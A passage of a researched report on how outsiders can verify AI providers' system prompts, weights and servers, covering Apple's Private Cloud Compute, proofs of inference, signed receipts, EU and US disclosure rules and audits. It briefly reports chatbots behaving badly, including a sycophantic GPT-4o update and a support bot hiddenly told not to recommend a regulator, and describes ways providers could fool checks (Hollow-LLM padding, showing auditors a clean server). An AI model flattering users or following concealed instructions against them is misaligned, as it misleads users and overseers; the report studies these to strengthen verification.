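A server running unlogged software therefore never receives a request it can read. A prompt log would need the same kind of enforcement, which PCC shows can work in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Each server runs only code that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add code while the server is running. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging. An employee who wanted to secretly change the server's code would first have to get a new release signed and logged.

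PCC also hides who is asking. Each request carries a single-use token that doesn't identify the user, and an outside company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the device's internet address. Apple did this for privacy, but it also makes cheating harder, because Apple could recognise an inspector only by guessing from the wording of its questions. This protection depends on the relay companies, Fastly and Cloudflare. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that person's requests to a compromised server.

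Apple writes the software that does the checking, so users have to trust that software too. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the relevant iOS and macOS programs and confirmed that they use the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handle tokens.

### What researchers can inspect

Apple publishes the binaries of every production release of Private Cloud Compute. Researchers can run, modify and debug the software on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Apple has also released the source code of some important components, including the one that creates and checks attestations. According to *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

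The research environment runs demonstration models, so a researcher can study how the server handles a request but not how Apple's production model would answer it. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the binaries. Grok's antisemitic posting in July 2025 lasted about a week. If a PCC release contained a similarly bad instruction, outsiders could see from the log at once that the software had changed, but they might not be able to read the new version until long after the damage.

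PCC's builds aren't reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source produced the published binaries. Dittmar and colleagues found that the live service didn't behave as the published source suggested. Each request includes a token showing that the device may use PCC, and the source includes code to check the token's signature. The researchers replaced the signature with zeros, and the live server still accepted the request. They concluded that the check exists but doesn't seem to be switched on. They could also use some "one-time" tokens two to five times.

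These flaws didn't let anyone skip authentication altogether, because a request still needed a second, valid token. But they show that reading the source can mislead someone about what a server does, even in a system built for inspection. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but left the checks unchanged.

Another outside researcher found a more serious flaw that potentially let attackers write files with full privileges while a PCC server was starting, and redirect data about the model's operation to a server outside PCC. Apple paid the researcher $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Attestation could not have warned users about a flaw like this, because a server can accurately report the hash of faulty software.

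### The move to Google's cloud

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres to run larger models that it had built with technology from Google's Gemini. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple is keeping its own PCC servers as well. The two versions depend on different companies:

| | PCC in Apple's data centres | PCC on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the data centre | Apple | Google |
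| Main processor | Apple | Intel, with TDX |
| Chip that runs the largest models | Apple | NVIDIA Blackwell GPU |
| Security chip | Apple's Secure Enclave | Google's Titan |
| Company that approves the software | Apple | Apple |

The security blog flyingpenguin criticised the change in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, pointing out that the system no longer includes Apple's own Secure Enclave and that the builds still aren't reproducible. The original PCC builds weren't reproducible either. The loss of the Secure Enclave is a less convincing objection for someone who suspects Apple itself, because Apple doesn't make the chips used to attest the servers on Google Cloud.

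Users now depend on Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well, which is a practical concern because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from Intel servers. Apple lists several precautions in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, which should stop a stranger from passing off another machine as part of the service. For components that could leak users' data, it requires evidence rooted in at least two independent vendors, so an extracted Intel key should not be enough on its own. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software, not just the protected virtual machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose.

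Apple did not have all of this in place at launch. It said it would phase in the protections over the summer and publish research tools and an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a major expansion of the guide on 7 July, but the new table of contents had no chapter on Google Cloud.

### The system prompt in PCC

In PCC, the user's device builds the request, including the prompt, whereas an ordinary chatbot's provider assembles the text on its own servers. This let Dittmar and colleagues build their own chat program and send PCC custom requests. In one experiment, they gave the model identical résumés under different names, and it declined to choose between them. When they changed the system prompt to force a choice, it always picked the first résumé, whatever the name.

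A researcher who controls a Mac can therefore see and replace instructions that the device sends, after disabling some of its security protections. For features that work this way, outsiders can get better evidence about the prompt than any published web page provides.

The server may still add text. ConductAtlas shows that the July guide has chapters on an agent that coordinates tools across several servers, an agent that handles multi-turn conversations, and settings and files that Apple can distribute to running servers. Any of these could in principle carry instructions that never reach the device. Neither of Apple's two announcements states whether the log covers such instructions. If it doesn't, Apple could change them without a new software release, which is the problem in Case B.

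Apple's evidence about the weights is also incomplete. Apple protects model files from alteration as it protects code, but its promise to log measurements covers only code. To check whether the model had changed between December 2025 and early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues repeated some of their questions and compared the answers. The results matched, which suggests that the model hadn't changed, but a hash of the weights would have been more direct evidence.

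### Two servers that pass the same check

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built an experiment that shows what a check like PCC's can miss. They were interested in a new Apple service that uses PCC to turn raw camera data into photographs that people can authenticate. Their simulated client accepted a server if its attestation was valid and its measurement was in the log.

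They wrote two server programs and put both in the log. Each resized a photograph and returned it. The second also saved a gradient, a set of numbers used in training a neural network. For one neuron in the first layer, the gradient for each weight is the gradient for the neuron's bias (a constant in its calculation) multiplied by the matching input:

weight gradient = bias gradient × input

If two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the saved weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.4. Dividing both by 0.5 gives back the original pixels, so anyone who has the gradients can recover the picture.

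The researchers sent 27 photographs to both servers. Both servers passed every check and returned identical files. The second server had used a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph, which the researchers reconstructed from about 48 kilobytes of saved data with no more than rounding error. The second server was at most about two milliseconds slower. When the researchers removed the second server's measurement from the log, the client rejected that server, so the checks were working.

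The experiment ran in ordinary software containers and is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. The researchers also authorised the program with the extra code themselves. In PCC, someone inspecting the binaries might have found that code. The result is still useful because none of the safeguards failed. The signatures were valid, the log was intact and the client enforced its rule. Husain and Nguyen quote a 2004 paper by Haldar, Chandra and Franz that had already made the general point that cryptography "is not suitable for certifying behavior".

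A logged program that added a sentence to users' prompts would pass the same check. Unlike secret copying, though, the added sentence might change the replies enough for a tester to notice.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which Google describes as comparable in security to a typical TEE. Only attested programs can run on the trusted servers, administrators can't log in to them, and the servers check one another before exchanging data. According to The Hacker News (2025), the system also discards inputs and results when a session ends.

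Outsiders can inspect less of Google's service than of Apple's. *OpenPcc* (2026) judged the assurances of Google's service difficult to verify because the code was closed and Google had published no binaries. At launch, Google's technical brief listed deeper verification by outsiders as future work.

Google has relied more on commissioned reviews. The security company NCC Group examined the design of Private AI Compute and then some of its components, according to its *Public Report* (2025). Its full report covers the source code of the server that receives users' requests, the relay that hides their internet addresses, and the log that Google uses to match binaries. Trail of Bits lists another review of Private AI Compute from September 2026.

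A review like this can be more thorough than anything a volunteer could do with a binary, because Google can show its contractors the source code. But it covers only particular components at a particular time. If the reviewers publish the hash of the software they examined, a user's device could use attestation to recognise that version later. Without the hash, users have to trust that Google hasn't made an important change since the review.

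### WhatsApp and Incognito Chat

WhatsApp's Private Processing applies similar methods to AI features in the app. In May 2026 WhatsApp added Incognito Chat, a private mode for conversations with its AI. A chat is a harder case than a summary of a few messages, because the model's replies are less constrained and its instructions can affect advice on almost any subject.

NCC Group's *Reports* includes a 2025 review of WhatsApp's message summaries, and Trail of Bits has reviewed Private Processing as a whole. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes one of the problems Trail of Bits found, a flaw in the relay protocol that could have let someone work out who had sent a request. The flaw most directly threatened users' privacy, but it could also have weakened verification, because an operator that can identify users can treat them differently.

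Proof that a conversation is private shows little about the model's instructions. Hidden notes in WhatsApp's help pages told its support chatbot not to recommend a regulator. Meta could prove that none of its staff can read a conversation even if the model in it follows a rule like that.

### Frontier developers and smaller hosts

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* presents a design for running models in TEEs. It distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner, and the service provider that supplies the computers. The design works well for a company that wants to run its model in someone else's data centre without exposing the weights or users' messages. But someone checking a system prompt usually needs to check the model's owner. *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

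Smaller companies already sell attested inference. Prem, for example, uses AMD or Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs and can attest both the processor and the GPU. Google also rents out the necessary parts. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced open-source tools that let an app send encrypted prompts only after it has checked the server. It also announced that Intel can independently verify attestations for one of Google's services.

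These hosts could go further than Apple or Google if they served open-weight models with open-source software. A customer could then rebuild the server program, hash the public weights and compare both with the attestation. The host would have no trade secret to protect in the program or the weights, and could also publish its prompt template.

### How the services compare

In the table, "unclear" means that the evidence above doesn't settle the question.

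| Service | Measured | Logged | Readable by outsiders | Device or app enforces the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC in Apple's data centres | Code: yes. Weights: protected from alteration, but measurement unclear. Prompt: unclear for text added by the server | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Code: all binaries, some source. Weights: no. Prompt: the part sent by the device, with effort | Yes |
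| PCC on Google Cloud | Code: yes, including the host's. Weights and prompt: unclear | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Code: binaries promised, host system open source. Weights: no. Prompt: unclear | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Code: no, as of June 2026. Weights: no. Prompt: unclear | Unclear |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
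| Prem | Code: yes. Weights and prompt: unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The companies disclose more about code than about weights or prompts, probably because code determines whether a server can leak data, while a prompt rarely affects that. In June 2026, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, set out four levels of cloud AI security, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). The lowest relies on company policy, and the highest adds defences against tampering with hardware and against attackers who infer secrets from a machine's activity. A service could reach the top level even if its operator never disclosed the model's instructions.

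### What would have to change

Apple could extend much of its existing system to cover the prompt. It would store every template, tool description and server-side instruction in files that the attestation covers, and add their hashes to the log. It would also need to do the same for the settings it can change on running servers, or prevent those settings from carrying text. The server would sign a hash of each rendered prompt, so that users could check what the model received in their own conversations.

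Apple would need to publish these files as readable text, ideally on the day they went live. A delay of up to 90 days may make sense for a binary with a security flaw that Apple is still fixing, but it makes much less sense for a paragraph about tone.

Husain and Nguyen recommend a similar approach to privacy. They want Apple to forbid the photo service from keeping unnecessary data, block most storage and outgoing connections, and let independent reviewers confirm the restrictions. An equivalent rule for a chatbot would prevent the server from adding text to a prompt unless the text comes from a logged file or the user can see it. Reviewers could check such a narrow rule more easily than they could predict everything a large program might do.

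A provider could also move the whole job to the user's device, as PCC does for some requests. The device would have a complete copy of the instructions, and the server would only have to prove that it added nothing. But rules against abuse could no longer be secret, and users could remove instructions they disliked. Dittmar and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote the system prompt in their résumé test. A company that relies on its prompt to prevent harm would therefore have good reason to keep it on the server.

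None of these changes would show how the model responds to its instructions. Researchers need to prompt the production model to find that out. Apple has promised them access to live PCC servers in a research mode on Google Cloud, which could help if those servers run the same weights as the production model.

### Does privacy hide harmful behaviour?

A service that deletes every conversation also deletes the evidence of what its model told people. A provider that can't see its users' conversations can't do the usual monitoring, which OpenAI did before it withdrew a version of o4-mini in 2025. A court would also have less evidence in a case like Asato's, because the log could show which software was approved in January, but the company would have no record of the messages or replies.

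This objection is strongest for open-ended services such as Incognito Chat, but the public may lose less than it implies. Outsiders can't read conversations on an ordinary chatbot either. They learn of a problem if the provider finds and discloses it, or if users complain. Users of a private service can still complain, and user reports helped Anthropic find the faults of August 2025. If the server signed each prompt and reply, a user could also prove that a screenshot was genuine.

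Outsiders can also send a model their own questions, without reading anyone else's conversations. The main obstacle at Apple is the lack of a public API, not privacy. Dittmar and colleagues had to get around Apple's restrictions and collect more than 60 access tokens from devices in their laboratory before sending more than 40,000 requests. They found that Apple's model did worse on a standard knowledge test than Apple had reported for the same prompting method, though differences in the set-up may explain this. An API for researchers would have made the work far easier, and PCC's anonymity would make it hard for Apple to treat researchers' requests differently.

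Providers can also collect some statistics privately. According to The Hacker News, Google says that Private AI Compute gathers only aggregate information for analytics, using a separate protected system. A classifier inside a TEE could count replies that encouraged self-harm and release only the total. It would miss any harm that its designers hadn't anticipated, and an engineer who saw the total rise could not read the conversations to find out why.

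Together, these replies answer the objection fairly well for harms that affect many people or that a tester can think to look for. They are weaker for harms that develop slowly in one person's long conversations. If a chatbot has persuaded someone of something false, that person may see no reason to report it, and in a private service nobody else can report it.

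## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in the hardware?

With attestation, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can physically reach the server. A cryptographic proof avoids this because the provider does extra calculations and sends evidence the user can check with software on an ordinary computer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim being proved is true, so a company could use one while keeping its weights secret.

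### How the proof works

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement:

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, size and layout of its layers) and a commitment to its weights. Like a hash, the commitment fixes the weights, but it also keeps them secret.
2. The user sends a prompt, and the provider returns a reply.
3. The provider produces a proof that this architecture, with the committed weights, turns this prompt into this reply.
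4. The user's software checks the proof against the architecture, commitment, prompt and reply.

The check has to be much cheaper than running the model, and random numbers make this possible. Most of a model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The checker picks two random numbers, say r = (1, 3), and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Both are (85, 193). If the provider had changed the 50 in C to 51, C × r would be (85, 196). An unlucky choice of r can hide an error, but the chance of this is at most about one in two billion if all the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near two billion. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

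Full proof systems build on this idea so that the checker never needs the weights. The provider first commits to its intermediate results. It then has to use random numbers computed by hashing those commitments, so it can't choose numbers that would hide an error.

The proof also requires the calculation to have one exact answer, which ordinary inference doesn't give because of rounding. Most proof systems therefore convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. A provider that serves the ordinary version may be unable to prove that its replies are honest, even when they are.

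### Including the system prompt

The prompt in the proof is everything the model receives, so it can include a published system prompt. The user's app would take the template from a public log, add the date and the user's message, and check the proof against the resulting prompt. If the server had used a different prompt that changed the reply, the provider couldn't produce a valid proof for the published one. If both prompts led to the same reply, the proof would still succeed, but the substitution wouldn't have affected what the user received in that conversation.

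A proof can also cover a secret system prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes the hidden prompt in the same commitment as the weights, the number formats and the token-sampling rule. Users could then confirm that the prompt hadn't changed since last month without learning its contents.

Text from tools is harder to verify. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems prove only the model's own calculation, so a provider could invent a tool's result. For the question about rain in Lisbon, a proof could show that the model received a forecast of rain and answered accordingly, but not that the weather service had forecast rain.

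### What proofs cost

In 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof of about 200 KB for a calculation by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, described a system that took about 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

Proofs for far larger models appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved calculations by models with about 30 billion parameters.

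| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 KB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
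| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 3,878 seconds for 152 tokens | 150 MB | 12 seconds | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The systems ran on different hardware (Song used a consumer graphics card), so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Committing to the weights takes the provider another 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. For Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

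These figures don't show an important difference in what each system proves. Solberg, who developed a competing system, points out that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. This is weak evidence about a system prompt, because a model will probably follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris" whatever its instructions are. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and neither setting checks random sampling. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the model stopped.

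But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so for now the system suits open-weight models. The most likely token also differed between Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 and the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text. The loss of quality may be small, since the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

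Song avoids the conversion by letting the server run the model normally. The provider records the calculation and later proves that randomly chosen parts are correct within a rounding tolerance. The default is 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of the work in a group were wrong, all 105 samples would miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a one in two trillion chance of escaping detection.

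The weakness is the threshold of one half, which would let a provider replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require 2,073 samples, and each proof would take about 6.6 times as much computation. At the default threshold, Song's full proof already took about 1,000 times as long as the inference.

Honest providers could also fail Song's check. In two types of layer, a default setting in PyTorch, a popular AI library, pushed 2,268 of 3,024 results outside the tolerance. Stricter arithmetic fixed this and slowed the server by only 1% to 3%.

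### What if the committed model isn't the advertised one?

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the reply, but not that they are the weights of the model the company advertises. Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with what they call a Hollow-LLM. A dishonest provider declares a large architecture and fills part of it with weights that have no effect on the reply. The provider can then answer users with the small model inside and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

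In the experiment, the small model had 6 layers and the declared one had 12, each twice as wide. The checker accepted the proofs, and the provider's cost of answering users didn't rise. A real model of the declared size took 2.4 to 3.1 times as long to run. The proof system worked correctly, but it wasn't designed to measure how much useful work the weights do.

Both models were tiny. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper also questioned the motive for the attack, since many customers judge a model by its answers rather than its size. Exaggerating the size a lot would probably show in the quality of the replies, and exaggerating it slightly would save little money. The attack also doesn't apply if the weights are public, because anyone can inspect them and compare them with the commitment.

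Gong and colleagues discuss several remedies:

- The provider could also prove that its weights aren't all zero. This would add to the cost, and an attacker might find other weights that pass but still do little.
- Auditors could give the model unusually hard questions, or switch off parts of it to see whether its answers change. This would make cheating riskier but couldn't rule it out.
- The provider could run the model in a TEE with attestation. A server forced to run every declared layer would lose the savings, but the empty layers would still add nothing to the answers.

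A better remedy for someone relying on a safety report is to link the commitment to the tests, much as attestation can link test results to a hash of the weights. An outside evaluator would demand proofs while testing the model and publish the commitment with the results. It would then matter much less whether the company had exaggerated the model's size.

### Signed receipts

A signed receipt takes far less computation than a proof because the provider only has to hash and sign some text. Guan proposed a format for such receipts, called AEX, in March 2026. The user's software asks for a receipt and can include a random number. The provider's server hashes the request and the complete reply, then signs a record that links the two hashes.

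Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces, so AEX includes the pieces in a chain:

new value = hash(previous value, hash of the next piece)

The chain starts from the hash of the request, and the provider signs the final value. If anyone between the provider and the user removes, adds or reorders a piece, the values no longer match. The user's software can also require a receipt, and a server that can't supply one is then supposed to return an error.

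This would help against the resellers that pass off cheap models as expensive ones. A reseller could replace GPT-5's reply with another model's, but it couldn't forge OpenAI's signature on the replacement. OpenAI would have to issue receipts, and customers would have to check them.

Receipts would also help in a dispute with the provider. Someone misled by WhatsApp's support chatbot could prove what they asked and what it replied, but the receipt wouldn't reveal the hidden note about regulators.

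Guan says explicitly that AEX doesn't prove which weights the provider used or that the provider added no hidden prompt. The format has an optional field for the hash of a rewritten request, but a dishonest provider could sign a false hash or leave the field out. Song objects that a receipt is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

### Which method could cover a frontier model today?

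Of the methods that produce evidence about the server, only attestation is efficient enough to cover every reply from a leading model. It slows large models by only a few percent under favourable conditions, whereas FlashProve would multiply the computation needed for each reply by more than 70. Receipts could cover every reply with almost no extra computation, but they only record the provider's statements.

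System prompts are also too long for the proofs demonstrated so far. Anthropic published FlashProve's results for requests of 1,024 tokens, and its published prompt for Claude Fable 5 is more than twice that long. The leaked version would probably exceed even the 16,384 tokens of Sable's longest test. Longer proofs may be possible but would take more time and memory.

A provider could instead prove a small sample of its replies. Gong and colleagues note that the provider can produce a proof later, when someone selects a reply for an audit. At 72 times the cost of inference, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7% to the provider's computing costs. If the provider had used a substitute model for 5% of replies, a random sample of 100 replies would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from the substitute. Someone other than the provider would have to choose the sample after the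 replies had gone out, and a missing proof would have to count as a failed audit.

This is the most promising use of proofs for now, because it could expose a provider that had extracted a chip's attestation key. But nobody has published such a proof for a closed frontier model, and Gong and colleagues knew of no company selling real-time proofs of this kind. The software also needs checking. Pogorelec reports that the FlashProve team used Lean to prove its protocol's security properties but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

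### Cases A, B and C

In Case A, an insider edits the live prompt. If the proof includes the published prompt and covers the whole reply, the provider can't produce a valid proof for a reply that the edit has changed. xAI could have discovered the May 2025 edit to Grok by checking such proofs. However, the user would have read the reply before the proof was ready. FlashProve handles requests in batches of 24, and at its published speed a full batch takes nearly four minutes. An app that relies on attestation can instead refuse to connect before any reply is sent.

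In Case B, the inserted text changes. If the provider must show everything it inserted, the user's software can detect a wrong date or an extra instruction, because a proof for the visible text will fail if a hidden addition changed the reply. If the provider may keep some of the text secret, the proof shows only that the text followed the committed rules. A receipt would reveal the change only if the provider chose to record it.

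Proofs are strongest in Case C, where the provider serves different weights under the same name. They can detect even compressed weights, which statistical tests often miss. In Song's experiments, every matrix multiplication with compressed weights fell outside the tolerance. A provider that changed its model would have to publish a new commitment or stop producing valid proofs. Like attestation, this requirement would have revealed the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but proofs for the updated model would have been valid even when its replies were sycophantic.

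## What do auditors and legal duties add?

Attestation, public logs and cryptographic proofs work only if the provider agrees to use them. A government can require disclosure and punish companies that lie. An auditor with access to a company's servers and staff can compare its statements with its internal records. Both approaches already exist in some form, but the public usually sees only a small part of the evidence.

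### The European Union's Code of Practice

The most direct requirement to disclose system prompts comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its lead drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Measure 7.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to include the system prompt in a Model Report, along with the principles the model should follow and the topics on which it should refuse instructions.

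The Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must provide it by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act also requires officials to protect any trade secrets they receive. A company can therefore comply fully without showing users any of its system prompt.

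The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that a company must submit the prompts for all its own products that use the model. These prompts can differ. Grok 4's chat prompt, for example, had an instruction about partisan political questions that its API prompt lacked. Chan's reading doesn't bind the AI Office. If the office took a narrower view, Chan thinks it could still request the other prompts under a separate measure on how companies build models into products.

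Even on Chan's broad reading, the Code's definition of a system prompt seems to exclude anything the server retrieves after the user has asked a question, because it refers to text that the model receives before a user interaction begins. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator was in a help page, so it might not count.

The rules on updates are also loose. A company must update its Model Report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also normally update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed. An ordinary prompt edit might not trigger an update, so the AI Office could have an old prompt for months without the company breaking these rules.

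Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the AI Act, and the Commission expects them to explain how they do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed by January 2026.

### Rules in the United States

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's replies unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet the transparency part of this rule by disclosing its system prompt, but the order doesn't require this, and the vendor can use specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

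The guidance that followed in December made prompts a lower priority. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to send feedback. System prompts are on a second list, for agencies that decide they need more information. That list also covers prompts and filters added by resellers, which is useful because a reseller can change a model's behaviour without involving the developer.

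Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for weak scrutiny of those contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

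California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish reports about those models. The largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require anyone to publish a system prompt.

| Rule | Must the company disclose its prompt? | Who receives it? |
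|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed and the model is in scope | The AI Office |
| US federal purchasing rules | Only if the agency asks for it | The agency |
| California's 2026 law | No | Nobody |

None of the rules in the table gives the public a right to read a chatbot's system prompt, so the prompts Anthropic and xAI have put online are open to more readers than those rules require.

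### When a disclosure is false

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or that refuses to give officials access to a model they want to evaluate. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and it can challenge the fine in court.

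These powers are new. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. Officials still have to find the false statement. Chan suggests that they ask companies whether their submitted prompts are current, compare them with leaked prompts, and request documents about how the company prevents unauthorised edits. A company that intends to deceive can lie about whether its prompts are current, and leaks are weak evidence. The documents are more promising because they should name systems and staff that officials can ask about.

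In the United States, a company that publishes a false system prompt could be breaking ordinary consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in 2025.

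That case concerned how well a system performed. A case over a system prompt could be simpler to prove, because an investigator with the server records could compare the published prompt with the one actually used. But the FTC would also have to show that the difference mattered to customers. Leaving out a rule against flattery might meet that test, but a trivial difference such as a missing comma would not. Careful wording could also protect a company. For example, Anthropic states that it publishes only one version of its core prompt, and that notice would probably protect it.

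California's law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It might apply if a company published a fake instruction to refuse help with biological weapons, but probably not if it hid an instruction about politics.

Federal agencies have a stronger position as customers. The Office of Management and Budget tells them to make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Under the executive order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing its model. A vendor that knowingly makes a false disclosure could also face a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages.

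### What an auditor can see from inside

An auditor with enough access could check a published prompt directly, without having to infer it from the chatbot's replies:

1. They read the live template on the servers and compare its hash with that of the published text.
2. They go through the deployment records to see which versions ran, when they ran and who approved them.
3. They check the access controls to find out whether one employee could change the prompt alone.
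4. They hash the weights that the servers load and compare the result with the hash recorded during safety testing.
5. They send messages from test accounts and inspect the rendered prompts, including any reminders or retrieved text.

The deployment records are especially useful because a snapshot can miss a short-lived change. Suppose a bad prompt runs for seven days in a year and the auditor checks the live prompt on 25 randomly chosen days. The auditor has only about a 39% chance of seeing the bad prompt. A complete record would show it, though the auditor would need some assurance that nobody had edited the record.

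Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; testing through the API and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to the system | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample |
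| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors check that the model they examined is the one deployed. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures of the model's behaviour. Auditors who can also hash the weights would have better evidence.

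At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An engineer could show them a server with the approved prompt while other servers ran a different one. Ruling this out requires AAL-4, which includes hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs. The most demanding audits would therefore rely on the same technical methods an outsider would use, but auditors could also inspect the buildings and read secret source code. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-4 not yet feasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if investment began soon.

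Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, so they have an interest in seeing more of this work. They still acknowledge that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They recommend that a certificate specify the model version and safety settings it covers, and lapse when these change significantly. A certificate for a chatbot could likewise include the hash of its system prompt.

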